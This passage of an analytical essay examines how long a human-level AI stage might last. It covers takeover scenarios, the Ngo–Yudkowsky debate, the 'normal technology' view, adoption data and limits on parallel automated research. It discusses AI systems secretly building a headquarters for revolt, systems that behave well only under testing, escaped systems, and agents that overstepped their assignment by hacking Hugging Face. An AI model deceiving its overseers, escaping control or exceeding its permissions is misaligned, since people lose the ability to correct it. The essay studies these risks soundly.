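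The speed of the human response is just as uncertain. Karnofsky expected warning signs, but pointed out that people in revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win. More hopefully, almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have a reason to resist it, whereas a civil war divides people whose interests conflict. The copies might also need longer to get rich than the argument suggests. Trading and software can make money quickly, but a new drug or machine needs prototypes, tests, factories and often a regulator's approval. These delays would give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

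### The missing governments

Karnofsky's scenario mostly involves a company, its AI systems and humanity as a whole. It leaves out geopolitics, though the United States and China would likely be competing for chips and AI talent well before the first human-level system appeared. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Compute should be far cheaper by 2036, but a project near that size would probably still involve government money and some government control.

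The government might then put the first millions of copies to work on weapons, surveillance or the supply of raw materials, which could give it an advantage over rivals sooner than general science would. It might also house the copies in a fortified site with its own power supply and a small, isolated staff. This would protect the project from foreign attack, but the site would also closely resemble the headquarters that the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario have to build in secret.

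Rivalry would also make a worldwide AI revolt harder. Two hostile states would have trained their systems separately, and each would be checking its own for signs of tampering by the other. Adding governments therefore seems to change the scenario more than weaken it. A united uprising becomes less likely, but a disaster that starts with people using their AI systems against each other becomes more likely.

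### Threats that move faster than their remedies

Mismatched speeds could be dangerous even if AI systems don't want anything. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time, and AI can do little to speed up some of these steps. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work with software, so both might move at the speed of AI, but Chan and colleagues note that defenders may still have to wait for slow human organisations.

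Suppose that designing a new biological threat takes a year of research, and that countering it takes a year of research followed by a year of manufacturing and distribution. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the threat could be ready in about five weeks and the remedy a year after that. The delay is still a year, as it was before AI, but attackers could now design ten threats in that time instead of one. Threats would pile up while factories worked on the first remedy, so the argument is strongest where attackers can keep producing new threats that need separate remedies. A broad defence such as better air filtration could avoid this problem if people installed it beforehand.

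Many dangerous technologies also need physical work. An attacker with a design for a new missile still has to build a factory, find materials and test the missile, and AI would not remove those delays either. The mismatch is greatest for threats that spread by themselves once made. Chan and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some safety research, and they acknowledge that advances in areas where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable.

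Ord writes that when AI does more of the research on AI, capabilities may advance faster than safety research, deliberation within the company or society's understanding of what is happening. People could also lose the chance to learn from the harm done by weaker systems. If a developer releases a model every six months while progress runs at six times its old pace, each release makes an advance that would once have taken three years. Regulators might never see the intermediate system whose failures would have warned them.

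Ord's mismatch depends on fast AI progress, so it would ease if research slowed down. The gap between viruses and vaccines comes from the difference between digital and physical work, so it could persist for decades even with no further progress in AI. Neither mismatch requires AI systems to share an aim, and the biological danger doesn't require one developer to control most of the world's compute. Wide access could increase that danger, since it takes only one malicious group with a capable model.

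### One careful project is not enough

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations about how difficult it would be to control advanced AI. Ngo, who worked on AI governance, was the more optimistic of the two. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they discussed, here means roughly human-level AI that its developers could scale up to something far more powerful.

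Yudkowsky argued that even in the best case, AGI would stay in the hands of a very few developers for only "a 3-month to 2-year period". Those developers could agree not to scale their systems to a dangerous level, but the period would end once the code had spread to too many others, any of whom could destroy the world by turning up the system's intelligence. Someone would therefore have to use an early AGI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act". His deliberately extreme example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He also reasoned that if people could do something like this without superintelligence, they could do it already, and he knew of nothing that would work.

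In this argument, superintelligence causes the final disaster, but the failure that leads to it happens earlier, during the human-level stage. That stage lasts only as long as every developer with the technology holds back, and one careful developer can't make the others do so. Yudkowsky expected the "weirdly ~human AGI" phase to last less than five years, though he was less sure of this than of some of his other claims.

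Ngo questioned whether the first developers would need such a drastic act. He suggested that early systems could speed up research on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) beyond what people could manage, and that AI might become very good at understanding the world before it became good at pursuing long-term goals of its own. Yudkowsky answered that alignment research would require dangerous abilities, such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo also expected early AGI to produce great wealth and many scientific advances, after which people would take the danger much more seriously. He thought the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", because it starts from the assumption that nothing more ordinary will work.

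Yudkowsky's dilemma also overlooks the possibility that millions of expert-level systems could do things that existing institutions cannot, such as checking most of the world's important software for security holes or monitoring large data centres, even if none of them is superintelligent. People haven't yet found a way to stop reckless AI projects, but that doesn't show that a workforce of this size couldn't. The systems would have to be trustworthy, though, so this still depends on whether they are aligned.

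### How quickly governments could respond

In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky took American and Soviet efforts to avoid nuclear war as the upper limit of cooperation between governments. He thought it more likely than not that a given government, such as that of the United States or Britain, would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis. Ngo asked whether the Cold War limit would still apply in a world that had "experienced a century's worth of changes within a decade". He also said that the Covid lockdowns, whose severity few people had foreseen, showed that governments could act drastically. Yudkowsky cited the pandemic as evidence of incompetence, because American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests.

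California and New York have since passed laws that require reports from leading AI developers. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside these companies or don't specify what the companies should measure. A government might therefore not learn that a developer had automated its research until much of Yudkowsky's period had passed.

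To make the disagreement more precise, Ngo compared possible policies with past efforts. He guessed that the United States and China could stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much competent effort as the world had put into banning chemical and biological weapons. He thought a ban on AI systems above a certain level of autonomy would take about as much as the fight against climate change, and a sincere joint project about as much as the Apollo programme. He called these guesses "wild speculations". Yudkowsky thought stopping other countries would take an effort closer to the First World War, including military threats against allies, because AI is easier to build than chemical and biological weapons and much more profitable.

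### How long control of chips could hold

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared AI with nuclear weapons. Ngo said that a pessimist in the 1930s might have predicted that people would be able to build atomic bombs in their back yards within thirty years of the first one, and that he, Ngo, would have had no good answer. Once people understood how bombs worked, they could control them by restricting enriched uranium. Limits on compute might do the same for AI. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought AI would be harder to contain. Bombs don't earn more money as they get bigger, and nobody knows how far a developer could scale up an AI system before it became uncontrollable. Better software also lets people build the same system with fewer chips.

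Later evidence partly supports Yudkowsky's estimate of the time available. Chan and colleagues cite a four-month gap between the best open and closed models, which is near the short end of his range. But someone who has a model may still lack the chips to run millions of copies or train a much stronger successor. If a few companies and states still held most of the compute, a careless newcomer with a human-level open-weight model would be far less dangerous than a careless leader. The argument about careless projects therefore depends heavily on who controls the chips and for how long.

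Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers might keep AI contained for seven years if they controlled all the chips used for training, everyone knew where the danger began, and better software reduced the hardware needed by a factor of no more than 44. Better software reduced the hardware needed for image recognition by that much between 2012 and 2019. At the more recent pace that Chan and colleagues use, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a 44-fold gain would take about two years. Automated researchers working on the problem could shorten this further. As training came to need less hardware, governments would have to extend their controls to smaller and smaller collections of chips.

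## The case that such a world can adjust and last

Some writers think wide access to AI could make the human-level stage safer. They argue that AI's effects depend on how people use it, and that people, firms and governments change slowly. Some also expect AI to remain a collection of tools, or progress to spread so widely that nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected the stage to end once too many developers had the technology.

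### Why a better model changes little at first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to take decades to change society because it has to go through the same steps as earlier technologies. Someone has to turn a new model into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Slides by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each step.

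| Step | Example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Scarce hardware, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Unreliable systems, knowledge that organisations never write down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Habits, time needed to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Laws, company structures, professional rules |

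The last step can take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who installed it saw large gains only after they had redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to help predict it. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because each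 round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, which companies could expand only gradually. By contrast, the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could practice by playing against itself.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that in tests of AI agents over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan also estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the job would still take two thirds as long as before.

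Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, and Narayanan thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and expect the people to keep up at most tasks. Their argument is therefore mainly about resilience, and is less help in predicting how long AI systems will stay at about human level.

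A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. The objection has some force, because one would also expect a slow start from a technology that later breaks the pattern, so it isn't possible to tell from the early years which kind AI is.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can usefully estimate when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to cause a disaster, though most writers on the subject try. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. For AI catastrophes, there are no past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

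They are also sceptical of detailed scenarios. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they recall the predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021 about AI in 2026. His technical predictions were very accurate, but his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he later conceded. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

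They would rather have governments prepare for unpredictable shocks. Resilience, as they use the word, includes limiting damage when something goes wrong and changing where necessary. They propose some measures that would help in almost any future, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against known threats. Others, such as releasing open models and encouraging competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

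Yudkowsky would see the release of a sufficiently capable open model as the disaster itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, so restrictions would need extraordinary international coordination. Restrictions would also leave many users dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect all its users at once, much as worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows.

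Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems without first making them perfectly aligned. Engineers already know how to limit a program's permissions, monitor it, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. A system would have to do well at less important work before an organisation trusted it with anything critical. This screening would catch a clumsy system, but a system that behaved well only during tests could pass. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect that as AI gets better at deceiving people, it will also get better at helping them detect deception.

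Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap in assessing whether the human-level stage would be stable, because armies that fear each other may adopt AI before it is reliable enough for hospitals to use.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reform. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious changes to keep working. For instance, if AI finds drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, someone should ask whether trials could be quicker. Slow institutions protect people from bad technology, but they also delay good technology and the defences that a resilient society needs.

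### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task. One service might translate documents, another design a machine part and a third check the design for mistakes. Some services would develop new ones. The collection would be generally intelligent if it could provide a service for almost any task, including tasks nobody had thought of before. Stories of AI takeover usually involve an agent with its own goals, but no single system in this collection would pursue an aim across all the tasks.

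Drexler applied this to the intelligence explosion. AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate one after another with separate tools. Progress could then speed up greatly without any agent rewriting itself. People would choose the goals and check the results passed from one service to the next. Someone might eventually build a dangerous self-improving agent, but by then the world would already have very powerful services to defend itself with.

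Drexler's proposal gives much more support to the idea that the transition could be orderly than to the idea that it could be long, because he expected AI services to reach superintelligent levels. He also warned that these services could help criminals, or help someone build the kind of agent he considered unnecessary.

Developments since 2019 fit his picture only partly. Companies sell AI as a service, and they start and stop copies for particular jobs. But the same general model now does the translating, designing and checking, and customers want agents that can work for days with little supervision. Agents given a limited assignment can also go beyond it, as the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face showed.

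### Gains that spread

Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled an economy of scanned brains, gave a different reason to doubt that one system would take over. In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that a single project might find a few deep insights and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which firms buy, copy and build on. A company that improves its own tools still depends on thousands of others for parts, knowledge and customers, so the whole economy grows and no single company can easily get far ahead.

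One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built pioneering computer tools in the 1960s and used them to make better tools. The ideas changed computing, but the team never outgrew the rest of the industry. The example is suggestive, though human researchers still had to do the thinking with Engelbart's tools, whereas automated researchers would do it themselves.

Whether rivals could keep up with the leading developer depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI software takes to double in quality. If every developer follows the same path, then:

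leader's advantage = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, a leader with a four-month head start has software about 1.9 times as good as its rivals', and two rivals working together could roughly match it. If quality doubled every half month, close to the pace at the end of the faster worked example above, the same head start would amount to eight doublings, making the leader's software 256 times as good. Power also depends on chips, money and allies, but the calculation shows why a balance of power that looks stable now might not survive an intelligence explosion.

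The recent case for a lasting balance assumes that doublings stay fairly slow. If training a new model takes months, a developer with a short lead can complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up. It would also have to gain control over them in that time, and winning elections or cornering markets usually takes years. Sabotaging rivals over the internet could be much faster, so the balance depends heavily on computer security. Weaker competitors would have a reason to join forces against a leader that threatened all of them, as states have often done.

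A world with many comparable systems would also give developers more chances to learn. If one system turned out to have dangerous goals, people could use others to contain it and then train its successors differently. This assumes the other systems wouldn't help it. Competition might also push careful developers to drop safeguards that slowed them down, so the balance could last while the systems became less trustworthy.

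There may not be many competitors, either. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI-driven improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. But he also sees two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly with the best models. A short gap between open and closed models supports Hanson's view, but the concentration of chips and money among the leading companies counts against it.

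### Adoption in late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, the figures mostly support the claim that adoption is gradual. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily.

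The difference between those two numbers matters because occasional use changes little. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Profits have been slower to change. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. This fits the history of electricity, but profit is an imperfect measure of change. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and then lowers its prices, customers benefit and profits may hardly change.

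Employment figures are harder to reconcile with a slow transition. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from employers not hiring, and the two organisations name AI as a possible cause.

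AI is probably at most part of the explanation, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are other plausible causes. The size of the gap also depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Narayanan and his colleagues found that companies blaming layoffs on AI were under financial pressure in every case they examined, but this doesn't explain the missing hires. An employer can stop recruiting junior staff long before it reorganises its work around AI, so AI could affect jobs sooner than one would expect from the adoption figures.

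These figures also describe systems that still need a lot of human help. A human-level system might read a firm's documents, ask its staff questions and learn the job much as a new employee does. That would remove some of the delay, since the software would adapt to the organisation instead of the other way round, but licensing rules, legal liability and the need to earn people's trust would remain. Past adoption rates are therefore a better guide to medicine and law than to unregulated office work.

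### Overload before wide adoption

Slow adoption protects an institution only if the burden on it grows slowly too. Suppose that one researcher in ten uses AI to write eleven times as many papers, and the other nine carry on as before. The total doubles:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

The people who check the papers then have twice as much work, even though 90% of researchers have changed nothing.

Something similar has happened at arXiv, a free server where scientists post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to the server's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher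 Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That is an increase of about 4% in a month. Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so the limit produced no visible slowdown. The total could have been higher without the limit, and one month is little evidence. But a limit per person restrains only the most prolific submitters, so it would not stop growth that comes from more people each submitting one or two papers.

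The case offers some support to both sides. The server kept running and changed its rules quickly, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. But it also had to ration access for everyone, including careful scientists with three good papers ready.

Other institutions have less freedom to do this. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which is good for lawyers' employment. But judges have to deal with the extra cases, and a court can't simply limit how many each citizen files. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that competitors in law and science may use AI to produce more and more against each other, with little benefit to society. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may therefore be the first to struggle, because their staff must handle AI-assisted demand at human speed.

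### When the AI companies adopt first

The main objection to the adoption argument is that AI companies use their own tools as soon as they work, without needing a hospital's approval or a customer's cooperation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes Anthropic's claim in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. At the time, most US businesses were not using AI at all.

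Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that AI progress could speed up dramatically without most of the public or policymakers really noticing at first. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI research will be automated end to end. In that case, slow adoption of AI elsewhere would not lengthen the human-level stage, and could leave the rest of society defending itself with older tools.

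Narayanan replied to this kind of reasoning in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work it had automated. He argued that a company can give a task to AI without automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process or making progress faster. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to remain necessary for work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what to do between well-defined tasks.

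He also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere consult similar models and end up with similar ideas.

This is a good answer to anyone who measures progress by the share of code AI writes, but it is less convincing as a prediction about AI companies. Salvaggio reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI help. Benchmarks can exaggerate how useful a system is, as Narayanan often points out, but the estimate suggests that automating tasks has helped Anthropic improve its systems faster, as well as produce more code.

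Narayanan also replies that even a self-improving AI would meet limits outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its designer. Such trials limit how quickly better AI could cure diseases, but not how quickly it could become better at AI research or at breaking into computers. An attacker or an escaped system also doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt new technology.

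Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the objection. They write in their newsletter that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could end human control. He thinks it would be better to regulate that loop than the amount of compute a developer uses. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the first agents' papers. The case for an orderly world therefore depends on people staying involved in AI research, either because AI systems can't manage without them or because governments require it.

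## How many researchers can usefully work at once

If AI systems could do AI research without people, a developer could assign millions of them to it. But twenty million researchers might make little more progress than a hundred thousand, because extra researchers help only if there is separate, useful work for them to do. If that work ran short, the human-level stage could last well beyond the point when AI research was fully automated.

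### Why twice the staff does not mean twice the progress

Phil Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that everyone can use an idea once it exists, so finding it again is worth almost nothing. A second car factory doubles the number of cars made, but a second laboratory adds little if it finds the same algorithm as the first. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and fit the results together.

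Coordination also takes time. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the team's size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) credits this observation to Brooks's law, a 1975 rule about software projects.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most that N workers can gain when a share s of the job has to happen in sequence:

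greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If a tenth of a project has to be done sequentially, ten workers can finish it about five times as fast as one, and even a million workers can't finish it ten times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, such as simulating certain physical systems, are sequential by nature. A larger workforce can still take on a larger problem in the same time, for instance by exploring a hundred training methods instead of one, but this helps only if the extra methods are worth exploring.

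AI agents already run into these limits. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described using sixteen agents in parallel to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Carlini found adding agents stopped helping when they all ran into the same large bug.

### Trammell's ceiling

In the usual growth equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are ten to begin with or ten billion.

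Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots more quickly or cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers, with today's tools, will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

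He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer in the past, so the historical record would show little sign of a ceiling. Full automation could change this by making researchers plentiful very quickly.

More chips wouldn't remove the limit, because a developer can't try every possible model. If a model had ten trillion parameters and each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, partly based on earlier results. Each training run is also a long series of calculations that depend on one another.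 Extra chips let a developer do more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, and the earlier growth equation gives an idea of how much they differ. Let P be the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If P is lower than the number available, the equation becomes:

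(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × P^λ

Suppose P grows in proportion to A^q, while the workforce grows in proportion to A as before. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λq−β), so progress speeds up only if q is above 1/r. The last column below uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values from the faster worked example, and assumes that the ceiling limits research from the first day.

| Trammell's case | How quickly the ceiling rises | Time for nine doublings of software quality |
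|---|---|---|
| Explosion as usual | At least as fast as the workforce (q = 1 or more) | 17 months |
| Slower explosion | More slowly than the workforce, but faster than research gets harder (here q = 0.8) | 30 months |
| Higher but steady growth | Just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty (q = 0.72) | 41 months |

If the ceiling rose even more slowly, progress would slow down. With q = 0.5, nine doublings would take about nine years, roughly as long as in the slower worked example.

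An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but no longer sufficient. Trammell still expects automation to cause a technological explosion eventually, and says only that the usual evidence for one is incomplete. That claim seems right, but it doesn't show that the ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once is low. If a billion automated researchers could already work together usefully, the ceiling might not matter until AI was well past human level.

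Trammell gives three ways AI could speed up research without adding copies. Each system could get better at research much faster than a person can. AI systems presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies, and some economic models suggest that this would help technology a great deal. Developers could also make their systems differ more in how they think than people do.

A developer can also run fewer copies faster. The simulations by Davidson and Houlden start with 30 copies of each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. If λ is 0.3, the extra copies make research only about 2.8 times as fast, while the extra speed could make the thinking itself 30 times as fast. A developer gains more from speed when it is harder for many researchers to work usefully at once.

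But better individual systems may not be enough to keep progress going. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models systems that become more capable but no more efficient to run. Their number stays fixed, and in the model a fixed population can't sustain even steady exponential growth. A fixed limit on how many systems can usefully work at once would be a similar obstacle, since copies beyond it would add nothing.

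### Why each round takes time

Even if researchers could divide their work perfectly, a new system can't help with research until someone has finished building it. Ord studies the effect of this delay, the generation time, on an intelligence explosion. The growth equation leaves out this delay, because it treats progress as continuous. Under full automation it can be written as:

dA/dt = k × A^p

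The exponent p equals 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 exactly when r is. In that case the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord's reasoning shows why this can't happen if the generation time is fixed:

1. AI improves in rounds, and each round adds a finite amount.
2. If every round takes at least a certain time, only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date.
3. A limited number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

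Growth can still be far faster than exponential. With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, the first five rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is finite after every round, and it could reach infinity by a given date only if the rounds shortened quickly enough.

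Chalmers's series of ever shorter doublings, which Ord traces to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, has rounds of this kind. The table compares it with a version in which every round takes at least three months.

| Round | Computing speed afterwards | Length of round, no minimum | Total time, no minimum | Length of round, three-month minimum | Total time, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
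| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 3 months | 3.75 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 6 weeks | 3.88 years | 3 months | 4 years |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 4 hours | Just under 4 years | 3 months | 6 years |

If rounds had no minimum length, infinitely many would fit into four years. With a three-month minimum, computers are 32 times as fast after four years. After six years they are 8,192 times as fast, compared with 8 times at the original pace of one doubling every two years. Once rounds reach the minimum, speed doubles every three months. Growth would be even quicker if the faster researchers achieved more than a doubling in each three-month round.

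The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds don't have to double each time for the total time to stay finite. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times and so on, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years. If the generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, and so on, the total time has no limit, but the hundredth round would end after about ten years and the millionth after about 29.

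Generation times vary widely in practice. Ord notes that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if nobody improves the model itself. He thinks the most likely pattern is acceleration as AI takes over the work, then steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

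The world could leave the human-level stage without infinite growth. If superintelligence were five generations beyond the first automated researchers, a minimum of three months per generation would guarantee only 15 months. Ord stresses that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. His result rules out the most extreme growth curves, but many dangerous ones remain. It also gives outsiders a specific measure to watch, generation time, which he suggests governments could require leading developers to report.

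### A hundred Einsteins

Copies of one model may find fewer ideas than the same number of different people. Trammell says that the biases of today's systems are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Suppose that solving a problem takes one unusual idea, and each researcher has a 1% chance of having it. A hundred independent researchers would solve about 63% of such problems, and a thousand would solve nearly all of them. Now suppose the researchers are copies with the same blind spots. On half the problems none of them can ever have the idea, and on the other half each has a 2% chance. The average researcher is as good as before, but a hundred copies solve only 43% of the problems, and a million copies never solve more than half. (Shared blind spots could also make copies fail together, which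 is a danger in its own right.)

A developer can reduce this problem by giving copies different roles and information. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. They formed three teams, which worked on its design, its training schedule and its optimiser (the method that adjusts its parameters). In one test, a single agent made 100 attempts without finding an improvement. Most of those attempts adjusted settings that were already close to their best values. The teams found seven improvements, the first of which the single agent had never proposed.

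Specialised roles also reduce the risk that agents who share results will all settle on the same mediocre approach. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three arrangements for agents speeding up small programs that run on AI chips. Agents with specialised roles and shared results produced programs that took 2% to 28% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1% to 34% less than those of agents that shared results but had no specialised roles. Both experiments suggest that organisation can make up for some of the similarity between copies, but neither tested this with a million copies.

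Copies of an AI system have a large advantage in coordination. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same project history as an experienced one and can read every log and line of code. He therefore expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once when machines replace humans. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that advised the others accounted for only 1.2% to 2.3% of the total cost.

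Coordination takes more effort when agents work on the same material. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to run small organisations, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. The agents spent 12% of their working time on coordination with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every agent had needed to keep up with every other one, that share would have risen from 12% to 96%. The organisations avoided this by developing hierarchies, in which most agents deal with only a few others. In Zarov and colleagues' simple model of a hierarchy, the share of time spent on coordination levels off as the team grows, so it need not stop a much larger organisation from working.

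A long shared history can also slow research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams of agents made less and less progress as their sessions grew longer, even when the agents could talk to one another. Another 30 proposals per agent improved one team's result by only 1.4%. On a task where parallel agents kept improving, a team that periodically discarded its old sessions still finished 15% ahead of them.

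### Growing teams on one fixed problem

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size agents begin to repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit. The fixed period matters because research also gets harder as it advances. If large groups got much further than small ones, researchers could mistake this added difficulty for the effect of group size.

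The closest published result comes from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between 1 and 1,024 identical agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The agents had no central manager and chose their own tasks. The scores are the percentage of tests the finished programs passed.

| Agents | Average for five difficult programs | Pandoc (a document converter) |
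|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
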